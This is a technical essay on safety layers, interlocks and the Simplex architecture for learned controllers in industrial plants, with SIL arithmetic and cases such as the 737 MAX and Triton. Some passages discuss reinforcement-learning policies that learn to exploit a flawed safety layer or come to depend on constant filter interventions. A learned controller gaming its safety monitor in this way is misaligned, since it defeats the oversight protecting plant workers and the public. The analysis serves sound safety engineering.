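In such a plant, the layer again depends on its sensors, because it must identify the emergency before it can respond. If two emergencies look alike and need opposite responses, handing over to the fallback no longer avoids the problem. The reasoning behind the theorem shows that the chances of a wrong response in the two emergencies add up to at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.2, the layer responds wrongly at least 40 percent of the time in one of them.

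A fallback can also prevent one hazard and create another. In the tank example, the layer shuts the valve while the learned controller may still be running the pump at full speed. The pump then pushes against a closed pipe and can overheat. The proof about the level remains correct, but the fallback should stop the pump too. At Buncefield, pressing the fire alarm started the firewater pump. That is a sensible response to a fire, but the petrol vapour had not yet ignited, and a spark from the pump probably set it alight.

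Two interlocks can each be correct and still conflict. Suppose a pump moves liquid from one tank to another. The first tank's interlock starts the pump when that tank is nearly full, and the second tank's interlock stops the pump when the second tank is nearly full. If both tanks are nearly full at once, the pump receives contradictory commands. Giving one interlock priority resolves the contradiction, but it also determines which tank overflows. If neither has priority, the pump may switch on and off until one of the tanks overflows.

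Shutting off the supply to the first tank would be better, but neither interlock does this. The shutoff also has to begin early enough for the supply valve to close in time. The designer therefore needs to calculate one recoverable set for both tanks. This set can be smaller than the overlap between the two separate sets, because a state can be recoverable for each tank alone even when no single response protects both.

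The designer also cannot calculate a statistical risk bound for each interlock separately and add the bounds together. As Wan and colleagues explain, what one interlock's observations imply about the plant may depend on how another interlock would react to events that the first cannot detect.

### The 737 MAX: a deterministic function with a bad sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The case is only an analogy, because the aircraft had human pilots and no learned controller, and Boeing added MCAS to improve handling. It is still useful because MCAS was deterministic, acted on a threshold, and had enough authority to cause a crash.

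MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. On Lion Air Flight 610, the first aircraft to crash, a replacement sensor read too high. According to the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated.

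Because MCAS was deterministic, it responded to the false reading as it would have to a real danger, moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. When the pilots countered it with their trim switches, MCAS reset and acted again five seconds after they released the switches. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could move it further than the pilots could correct with the elevator, their main control for raising the nose. During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

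Boeing had earlier built a more cautious version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, for a military tanker. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee reports that the tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing made similar changes to the 737 MAX. The FAA describes software that uses both angle-of-attack sensors, allows one activation each time the angle becomes high, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator control. Boeing also restored a warning that the two sensors disagree. The warning had been meant for every aircraft but worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

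The comparison of sensors and the limit on repeated action apply directly to industrial safety layers. The new limit on authority is harder to transfer because it lets the pilots overcome MCAS, whereas a safety-dominance rule exists to stop the learned controller from overcoming the layer. No later component can correct a false trip by a layer with final authority, so the layer's fallback must also be harmless when there is no emergency. Closing a tank's inlet is usually harmless in that case, unlike pushing an aircraft's nose down shortly after take-off.

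The case also bears on the systems objection. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Levin reports that the House committee also rejected the idea of a single cause. In its own hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate unintended MCAS activation as serious enough to require redundant sensors. But the Lion Air investigators also traced the sequence to one sensor with a high bias. A conventional search for single component failures, done well, should have caught the weakness, so the systems view adds to that search without replacing it.

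### An attack on the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders put malware known as Triton on the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the US Justice Department, as reported in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, the malware was designed to stop the plant's safety systems from working, which would have allowed the attackers to cause damage and injuries. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute and warns that the group was still targeting energy companies.

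The attack did not get that far. It twice triggered emergency shutdowns, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The plant lost production, but the shutdowns kept it from running without protection.

An intruder who rewrites the safety layer can replace the limits it enforces, and a proof about the original program does not cover the altered one. This differs from a learned controller bypassing the layer, because the rewritten layer can still have authority over the valves.

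Disabling a safety layer may not cause an immediate accident, because the process can continue normally until something else goes wrong. The plant's owner could have a long time to discover the tampering if a conventional control system fails dangerously once in 11 years, but only a day if a learned controller needs the layer's protection daily. With a learned controller, the owner therefore has more reason to check the layer's program regularly against a trusted copy, and to keep a relief valve or another defence that no computer can alter.

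### Is a single layer enough for a language model?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single enforcement layer can make language-model agents safe. These agents interpret instructions, make plans and carry them out with software tools or a machine. For an agent to be safe, its plan must follow policy and be one its user is authorised to request, it must be approved to operate in its surroundings, and its physical movements must stay within limits. The information needed to check these conditions arrives at different times.

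In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit three rooms. Before the robot leaves, software can check whether the caregiver may request those visits. The software can find out that one room is closed for a medical procedure only if it has current information about the building. A resident may also step into the corridor once the robot is moving. A check made before departure cannot detect the resident, and a check made only during the journey comes too late to stop the robot from starting an unauthorised task.

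Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose separate layers for the plan, the surroundings and the movement. The chance that all three work is the first layer's chance of working, times the second's given that the first works, times the third's given that the other two work. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this comes to 0.857, so about one run in seven would violate at least one requirement. If one layer is weak, improving the others may not make up for it.

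The title claims more than the argument supports. According to an appendix, certification by a single layer is logically possible, but any adequate design must make the three checks in stages, whether in visibly separate layers or inside one component. On this view, a single component that made all three checks would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. This is a good reason to keep the checks separate so that auditors can examine each one, but it does not show that a single device cannot have final control over the actuators.

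The paper also cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent for safety. It presents this result as consistent with its argument, not as proof. The agents' low scores do not show how well a single external layer could have protected them.

Worst-case limits can be practical for a narrow industrial task. Bensalem and colleagues reject them as too conservative, and also reject assuming the state of the world in advance, because it may change. Their view is plausible for a robot in a busy care home, but the tank's worst-case margin, with an accurate sensor, took up only 0.12 m of its 3.00 m height. The tank's designers can also settle the other two questions before the plant starts. The learned controller sets only one pump, so it has no other equipment to misuse, and the maximum flow and the valve's closing time define the conditions in which the layer works. A single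 layer can then prevent an overflow while the plant is running.

A worst-case limit also makes the model simpler to update, because the tank's guarantee does not depend on the model. Under the three-layer scheme, the owner must estimate the probabilities again after an update, since the new model may produce different plans.

The reply depends on the task staying narrow and the plant staying as its designers assumed. Suppose the owner lets a language model choose where to send the tank's contents. An operator asks it to use a spare tank, and it picks one containing a chemical that reacts dangerously with the liquid. The levels and flow rates may all be normal when the transfer begins, so a safety layer that checks only those would allow it. To stop the transfer, the layer would need a record of what each tank holds and rules for which liquids must never mix.

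## What happens when the learned controller keeps triggering the safety layer?

A sound safety layer is guaranteed to protect the plant from any controller only while the layer works. But valves seize and sensors fail, often without anyone noticing. A failed layer does no harm until the plant needs it, and how soon that happens depends on the learned controller. Two controllers with the same safety layer and the same proof can therefore have very different accident rates.

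### Demand rates and integrity levels

A demand is an occasion on which the layer has to act to prevent a hazard. The demand rate is the number of demands per year, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the layer does not work when one arrives. Multiplying the two gives the hazard rate:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The hazard rate is how often a demand occurs while the safety layer is in a failed state. Each such demand leads to an accident unless something else, such as a relief valve, prevents it.

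The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected, such as a shut-off valve that has seized open. They stay hidden until a demand arrives or technicians run a proof test, in which they trigger the layer and check the result. If these failures occur at a constant rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, a failure stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives this formula but restricts it to low-demand operation.

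*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes three modes of operation in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. Demands on the safety function arrive no more than once a year in low-demand operation and more than once a year in high-demand operation. In continuous operation, the safety function keeps the process safe as part of normal running.

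The standard also grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low-demand functions use the middle column, and continuous functions use the last. For high-demand functions, the standard allows either column but gives no guidance on which to choose. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the split between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary".

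An action gate with a cautious margin rejects some harmless proposals, and those interventions are not demands. But it is hard to tell afterwards which rejections prevented harm, so an owner who has to estimate the demand rate should count them all as demands.

### From one demand in ten years to one a week

Suppose a layer has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, or 0.00876 a year, and technicians give it a perfect proof test once a year. Let D be the number of demands per year.

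If the layer fails with s years left before the next test, the chance that at least one demand arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−Ds). The failure is equally likely to happen at any point between tests, so we average this over s from 0 to T. Multiplying by the failure rate gives

hazard rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

| Demands | Chance that a given demand meets a failed layer | Hazards per year | One hazard every |
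|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0042 | 0.0004 | 2,360 years |
| One a year | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 310 years |
| One a month | 0.0007 | 0.0080 | 125 years |
| One a week | 0.0002 | 0.0086 | 116 years |
| One an hour | 0.000001 | 0.0088 | 114 years |

Going from one demand in ten years to one a week multiplies the demands by 520 but the hazards only by about 20. Frequent demands reveal a failure sooner, so the safety layer is about 26 times less likely to be in a failed state when any one demand occurs.

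The simple product DλT/2 leaves out this effect. For weekly demands, it gives 0.23 hazards a year, 26 times the correct figure. For one demand in ten years, it is only 3 percent too high.

More frequent demands can also lower the SIL of the same hardware. In low-demand operation, its λT/2 of 0.0044 puts it in SIL 2, but in high-demand operation, its hourly failure rate of 10⁻⁶ puts it just inside SIL 1. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function may rely on a single set of hardware in low-demand operation, but in high-demand or continuous operation it must still work after a component fails. A learned controller that raises demands above one a year could therefore leave an unchanged, previously acceptable layer short of the standard.

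The formula simplifies by assuming that demands arrive at random, at a steady rate, and independently of the layer's failures, and that the layer has one channel and no self-diagnosis. It also assumes that failures are rare compared with tests, that each test finds every fault, and that the plant stays shut down while technicians repair the layer.

Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a similar system with repairs. The simulated layer failed once a year, was tested every tenth of a year and took about two days to repair. With ten demands a year, the simulation gave 0.356 hazards a year, compared with 0.368 from the formula. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024), in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*, derived a single exact expression for low, medium and high demand.

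Owners usually have to choose a demand rate before the plant has run. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, warns that if demands are more frequent than assumed, a hazard rate can exceed its tolerable limit by nearly ten times even though the safety function meets its specification. It recommends always designing for at least one demand every ten years.

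That floor may be too low for a new learned controller. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failure-free testing, an owner would need about 30 years without a demand to show, with 95 percent confidence, that demands arrive less often than once in ten years. Retraining the controller would restart the count. Until there is enough evidence, it is safer to assume frequent demands.

Designing for frequent demands can require much more testing. Lundteigen and colleagues analyze a valve that releases gas from a drum when the pressure gets too high. At two demands a year, meeting the tolerable accident rate requires a SIL 2 function with a proof test every 2,439 hours. At 20 demands a year, it requires SIL 3 and a test every 244 hours, or 36 tests a year. A tenfold stricter accident target would raise that to 359 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because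 the tests themselves wear out the equipment, and suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands.

### Why the hazard rate levels off

Under the formula's assumptions, hazards cannot outnumber the layer's failures. A hazard requires a failed layer, and each failure can cause only one hazard, because the first reveals the fault and the plant then stays shut until the layer is repaired. In the example, the maximum is 0.00876 hazards a year, or one every 114 years, even if the learned controller triggers the layer constantly.

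This ceiling is the part of the hazard rate that does not depend on the controller, so it is the figure to use for hardware failures in the controller-independent bound. An owner who uses 0.0004 instead is assuming that the controller will behave well.

More frequent proof tests barely help when the hazard rate is near its ceiling. Monthly tests would reduce the example's hazard rate twelvefold at one demand in ten years, but only by about a fifth at one demand a week, because a demand would usually expose the fault before a test did. To reduce the hazard rate substantially at that demand rate, the owner would have to make the layer fail less often, for instance by adding a second channel.

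With two channels, either of which can stop the plant, the hazard rate may rise, fall and rise again as demands become more frequent. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) attribute the fall to demands that reveal one failed channel while the other still works. Someone must check after every trip that both channels responded, because the working channel can stop the plant alone and the other's failure can go unnoticed. They also found that the standard low-demand formulas become far too pessimistic in this middle range, while the high-demand formulas can be too optimistic.

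The ceiling no longer applies if the plant keeps running during repairs. In Tveit's simulation with 1,000 demands a year, the hazard rate was 0.985 a year if the plant stopped for repairs and 6.0 if it did not. Few owners would restart with the layer still broken after a serious accident, but some might after a minor one. In the earlier example, a controller that made a demand every hour would make 48 during a two-day repair. The hazard rate would be about 0.43 a year, or 49 times the ceiling.

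Wear from repeated closures can raise the ceiling itself. Suppose each emergency closure has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leaving the valve stuck open. Weekly closures would add only 0.0005 failures a year, but hourly ones would add 0.088, ten times the original failure rate. The controller would then affect the valve's failure rate, which was supposed to be independent of it.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) suggests that the safety claim for a tank with a machine-learning controller can rest on conventional backup systems instead of on the controller. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly argues that layers of simpler guards can give strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI. The arithmetic supports both claims, provided that the owner either designs for the ceiling or treats the demand rate as one of those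 weak assumptions and checks it.

An action gate in front of the trip can also reduce the demands that reach it. If the gate misses one dangerous proposal in 100, at random, demands on the trip fall from one a week to about one every two years, and the hazard rate falls from 0.0086 to 0.0019 a year. The reduction would be smaller if the gate's misses came in bursts, or if the gate and the trip failed for the same reason.

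### Shared causes and the "possibly perfect" layer

A shared-cause failure is a single fault or event that disables several protections at once, or that creates a demand on a safety layer and also disables that layer. For example, if the learned controller and the safety layer share a level sensor that sticks, the controller can overfill the tank and the safety layer can fail to trip. At Buncefield, a faulty gauge similarly misled the supervisors and kept the alarms from sounding.

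Even a small share of such demands matters. In the example, the hazard rate was 0.0004 a year with one demand every ten years. If one demand in 100 came from a fault that also disabled the layer, those faults alone would add 0.001 hazards a year. Separate sensors remove this cause, but a technician can still miscalibrate both in the same way.

Keeping design mistakes independent is harder than separating sensors. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more often than once in a million.

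*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way around this problem when a complex channel A is paired with a very simple channel B. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was meant to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers could plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

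Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail because of a design fault, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain of this, so B has some probability pB of being imperfect. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. They cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, which gives

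probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

The multiplication is valid because perfection is a property of B's whole design, not of one demand. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. This would not hold if B were merely reliable, since a difficult demand could make both channels fail.

The independence holds for fixed values of pA and pB, but assessors have to estimate those values, and the same evidence can affect both estimates. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

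probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

With pA at 0.001, pB at 0.01 and C at 0.00001, the bound is about 0.00002, and half of it comes from C. Lowering pA and pB to 0.0001 each would cut their product a thousandfold, but the bound would still be just over 0.00001. They suggest this value for C partly because British nuclear assessors do not accept lower values for shared causes.

Sizewell's two channels both wait for demands, whereas a learned controller runs all the time and creates demands when it goes wrong. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound on the rate of accidents:

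accident rate ≤ M + F × pB

M is the rate of accidents from shared mechanisms such as sensors, F is the rate at which the controller would otherwise violate a safety requirement, and pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If pB is 0.001 and M is ignored, the bound on the accident rate is 0.001 × F. For a conventional controller that fails once in 11 years, the bound is 0.00009 accidents a year. For a learned controller that fails weekly, it is 0.052, or one accident in 19 years.

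That second figure is an average over two possibilities. The layer most likely has no design flaw and so never fails for that reason. But there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it has one, in which case the cautious assumption is that it fails at the first demand. The chance that a design flaw ever causes an accident is therefore at most 0.001, whichever controller is running. As with hardware, part of the risk does not depend on the controller.

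A failure probability measured by testing applies only to the mix of demands in the tests, and a retrained controller may produce a different mix. This is a practical reason to prefer a safety layer simple enough to be perfect, since a perfect layer handles every mix.

Training can, however, undermine the independence assumed in the product F × pB. If a policy learns by trial and error behind a flawed layer, and exploiting the flaw earns more reward, the policy may learn to enter states where the layer fails to act. The controller would then be more likely to fail when the layer is imperfect than when it is perfect. The probability of ever having such an accident would still be at most pB.

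### Unnecessary trips and repeated switching

A spurious trip is a trip that happens without a demand. It may come from a broken sensor, a design error or a limit that does not match the real danger. Adding a second channel that can stop the plant on its own makes missed demands less likely but adds another source of spurious trips.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows that a spurious trip can itself be dangerous. In May 1997, while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. As specified, a monitor treated roll rates that high as physically implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. It reset the connection, and the main instrument displays went blank for a time.

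Efforts to avoid false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer was programmed to disregard it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers was still in charge but could not send its commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added the condition to prevent false alarms. An owner tired of trips might similarly let a learned controller's health check suppress them, and the safety layer would then no longer be independent of the controller.

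Frequent trips can create strong pressure to act. If a weekly trip stops production for eight hours, the plant loses 416 hours a year, or 4.7 percent of its running time. A learned controller that raises output by 3 percent while the plant is running would still leave the owner worse off.

If the safety layer resets automatically, a controller that does not take the layer into account may repeat the same unsafe action as soon as it regains control, so that control of the plant switches rapidly between the two. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies that observed this "chattering". In the tank, a layer that trips at 2.88 m and releases just below that level could repeatedly open and close the valve.

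A gap between the trip and release levels slows the cycle. If the layer releases at 2.70 m and the tank drains at 0.001 m per second once the valve is shut, the level takes at least three minutes to fall far enough. That still allows hundreds of trips a day. A latch that needs a manual reset stops the cycle completely. A compromise is to permit a few automatic resets and then hand the plant to a conventional controller until an engineer has found the cause. This compromise also limits the demand rate.

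### Does training make a controller depend on the layer?

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that often triggers the safety layer, because training may not penalize interventions. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action and the layer substitutes a safe one that earns a good reward. If the training software credits that reward to the original proposal, the policy learns to propose the unsafe action again.

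Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether agents become dependent on the safety layer by training 880 of them in simulation. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times, both with the layer and without it. An agent that performed much worse without the layer had become dependent on it.

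These are average success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of layer that switches to a backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
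| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the safety layer. Training runs that differed only in their random seeds gave different results, so an owner cannot assume that a retrained policy will be as independent as the last one. A small penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. In 2D docking, the penalty also lowered success with the layer in place. The researchers left finding the best penalty size to later work.

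The most effective method overall was to train without the safety layer and penalise the agent for violating the safety limits. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real reactor. For training that has to stay safe throughout, the recommended method is to use the layer and penalise the agent when the layer intervenes.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its policy chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds without the layer and its penalty, so the policy acted almost twice as often. In a pendulum test where the wait was fixed and the policy chose only the action, the layer intervened on 80.6 percent of steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. On a plant, a layer used that heavily would in effect run in continuous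 mode, and its failure would create a hazard almost immediately.

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce achievable performance. Their filter is "perfect" in the sense that it replaces unsafe actions and no others. Any behaviour that a safe policy could produce therefore remains possible, so the best policy behind the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. This does not conflict with the results above, because Littlewood and Rushby use "perfect" in a different sense.

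The proof assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that training starts inside the safe set, and that the plant's behaviour and the rewards stay the same. It also requires the policy to run behind the same filter after training. Real safety layers usually do not meet the first condition. For example, the tank's priority switch trips at 2.88 m although the recoverable set extends to 2.90 m, so a policy that would gain reward by using the last 2 cm loses some of that reward.

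In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters that used neural networks. One predicted the car's path under each proposed action and allowed the action only if the fallback could still bring the car to a safe stop. Training with this filter produced no safety violations, and the resulting policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. The other filter relied directly on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through. Both results come from a car that can always stop safely.

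The theorem does not limit how often the policy triggers the filter. The reward it uses depends only on the executed action, so a policy scores the same whether it proposes a safe action or relies on the filter to substitute that action. A policy can therefore perform as well as possible and still trigger the filter at every step, so the theorem is compatible with Hamilton and colleagues' results.

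Adding a penalty for interventions would separate the two policies, but it also changes the objective, so the theorem no longer guarantees the best performance on the original task. An owner can measure the effect before installation by running each new version in a simulator, recording how often the safety layer intervenes, and comparing that rate with the demand rate in the plant's safety calculations.

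## How does the rule compare with the Simplex architecture?

Like a safety-dominance rule, the Simplex architecture gives a trusted component final authority over an untrusted controller. That authority alone does not determine when the component must step in, so Simplex also requires it to do so while its backup controller can still keep the plant safe.

### A way to replace software in a running plant

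The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex to let engineers change control software while a system was running, according to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998). Shutting down a large plant for an upgrade is expensive, and so is finding a bug in the new software after it has taken control. The same researchers demonstrated the idea on a standard semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

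The design has three parts. The high-performance controller is new or complex and has not been verified. Here, it is the learned controller. The high-assurance controller is a simpler, verified fallback. In every cycle, a decision module checks whether the high-performance controller can safely stay in control. The fallback and the decision module together make up the safety layer.

Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a student of Sha's, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha also considers the alternative of dividing the effort among several different versions of a program. According to Foo's slides on the article, Sha found that this can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters more.

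*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change any item, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct no matter how the fast sorting is done, even if a person does it by hand.

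Control is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks where the command would take the plant. If the fallback could still stabilise the plant from there, the command gets "the benefit of doubt". In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the complex main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can stabilise.

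### Full authority, too late

A plant with a single state variable x shows why the timing matters. The safe set is every x from −10 to 10, and in each cycle

next x = 1.2x + u

where the command u can be anything from −1 to 1. Without control, x moves 20 percent further from zero in every cycle. The fallback pushes back with u = −0.6x, cut off at −1 and 1.

At x = 5, the fallback pushes with full force and the next state is 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so it can just hold the plant there. Above 5, the distance from 5 grows by 20 percent per cycle even at full force. A plant that starts at x = 5.1 passes 10 on the 22nd cycle. The recoverable set therefore runs from −5 to 5, which is half the width of the safe set.

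Suppose a safety layer takes over at x = 10. It has complete authority, the learned controller cannot bypass or influence it, and it reacts instantly. The state still rises to 11 at the next step and 12.2 at the one after.

A Simplex decision module instead accepts a proposal only if the next state would be between −5 and 5. This is the admission condition in the safety theorem. At x = 4, the next state is 4.8 + u, so the learned controller may use any u up to 0.2:

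| State x | Commands the layer can accept |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.33 | Any, from −1 to 1 |
| 4 | −1 to 0.2 |
| 4.5 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 5 | Only −1 |
| Above 5 | None |

The layer has to act before x passes 5. At x = 4.9 the plant is still recoverable, but a command of 1 would take x to 6.88, and x would then pass 10 six cycles later even with the fallback in control. A layer that checks only the current state has to trip at 3.33, the highest state from which no single command can take the plant out of the recoverable set. Checking the command as well lets the learned controller operate between 3.33 and 5.

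Disturbances shrink the recoverable set. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 to x each cycle, the fallback can recover only from states up to 4.5. At x = 4, the highest acceptable command then falls from 0.2 to −0.4.

### Computing the recoverable set

Algebra is enough for this example, but most plants have several state variables that affect one another. One common method for such plants uses a Lyapunov function, a formula V that gives each state a number, rather like its energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The engineer looks for a value c such that, whenever V is below c, the plant is inside its limits and the fallback makes V fall. Under the fallback, a plant that starts with V below c stays in that region, since leaving would require V to rise.

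For the example, we can try V = x². While x is between −1.67 and 1.67, the fallback's command stays within the actuator's limits, so the next state is 0.6x and V falls by 64 percent. Beyond 1.67 the actuator caps the command, and a standard linear analysis no longer applies. That analysis certifies a region only a third as wide as the true recoverable set. Using this smaller region is safe, but the layer will often intervene unnecessarily.

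A gentler fallback, u = −0.25x, would extend the certified region to 4, but x would then shrink by only 5 percent per cycle. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that a controller proven stable and safe is suitable for Simplex only if its design also ensures that it recovers in time.

Reachability analysis can certify more states by following blocks of them forward in time. For example, after one cycle under the original fallback, the block from x = 4 to x = 4.1 covers 3.8 to 3.92. After eight cycles, all of it lies below 1.67, where the Lyapunov argument applies, and no state has passed 10 on the way, so the whole block is recoverable. Repeating this for other blocks, with a limit of 20 cycles, certifies states up to about 4.91.

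The analysis takes a lot of computation. With several variables, a block of states bends as it moves, so the software has to enclose it in a simpler shape that also contains states the plant could never reach. The error from these extra states builds up over time. Engineers usually run the analysis before the plant starts, because a calculation during operation might not finish within the control cycle.

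### Handing control back

Simplex can return control to the learned controller automatically instead of waiting for a manual reset. The hand-back threshold has to lie well inside the takeover threshold to limit chattering, as with the tank's trip and release levels.

The hand-back threshold should also be low enough that the learned controller's first command cannot do serious damage. In the example, any threshold below 3.33 guarantees this, even if the layer does not check that command.

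The gap makes a faulty controller trigger the fallback less often, but does not stop it from doing so repeatedly. If the learned controller always proposes u = 1 and regains control at x = 1.5, the layer must reject its third command. The fallback then needs ten cycles to bring x back below 1.5, and the sequence repeats. Simplex therefore needs a limit on automatic resets too.

The fallback must also be able to bring the plant to the hand-back point. At x = 5, it can only hold the plant in place. Control engineers therefore often use the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the plant back to its target. In this example, that region is every state strictly between −5 and 5.

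### When is a plant trip already Simplex?

Sha lists three properties engineers must verify in a Simplex design. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the software around it, the simple component must run on time, and it must work despite all the faults the designers have assumed. The first two largely cover the rule's requirements for no bypass, independence and reaction time. Simplex adds a switching boundary that depends on what the fallback can do, and usually a test for handing control back to the complex software.

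An ordinary trip works as a Simplex design if its fallback succeeds from every state in which it might have to start, after allowing for all delays. The tank's trip at 2.88 m meets this condition. The learned controller runs the pump, the verified fallback closes the inlet valve, and the decision module compares the level with 2.88 m. A manual reset replaces the test for returning control to the learned controller. A trip at 3.00 m would have the same authority over the controller, but it would not be a sound Simplex design because the fallback could start too late.

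The calculation is easy for the tank because a closed valve keeps it safe indefinitely. The plant in the example has no such resting position, since x grows unless something counteracts it. Its fallback has to be a working controller with its own power, sensors and proof of stability. Simplex is most useful for plants like this, where cutting the power would be dangerous.

### Two neural networks on trial

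*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture built around neural networks that control a balancing pole and a small rover. In each case, a hypervisor called CLARE divides a single chip into two virtual computers. One runs the network under ordinary Linux, and the other runs the fallback and the decision module and controls the motors.

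CLARE gives each side its own processor cores and memory. It can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, so a busy neural network is less likely to slow down the safety layer. On the rover, data passes through two one-way buffers, and each side can write to only one of them.

The balancing pole stands on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its state consists of two angles and their rates of change. A Lyapunov function combines these into an "instability index" that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the certified region. The safety layer takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back when it falls below 0.1. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In one demonstration, a push led the network to drive the pole towards instability. The fallback rebalanced the pole, and the network resumed control.

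The decision module tests only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, since a single bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable set. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and the certified region was much smaller than the true one, and they report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments.

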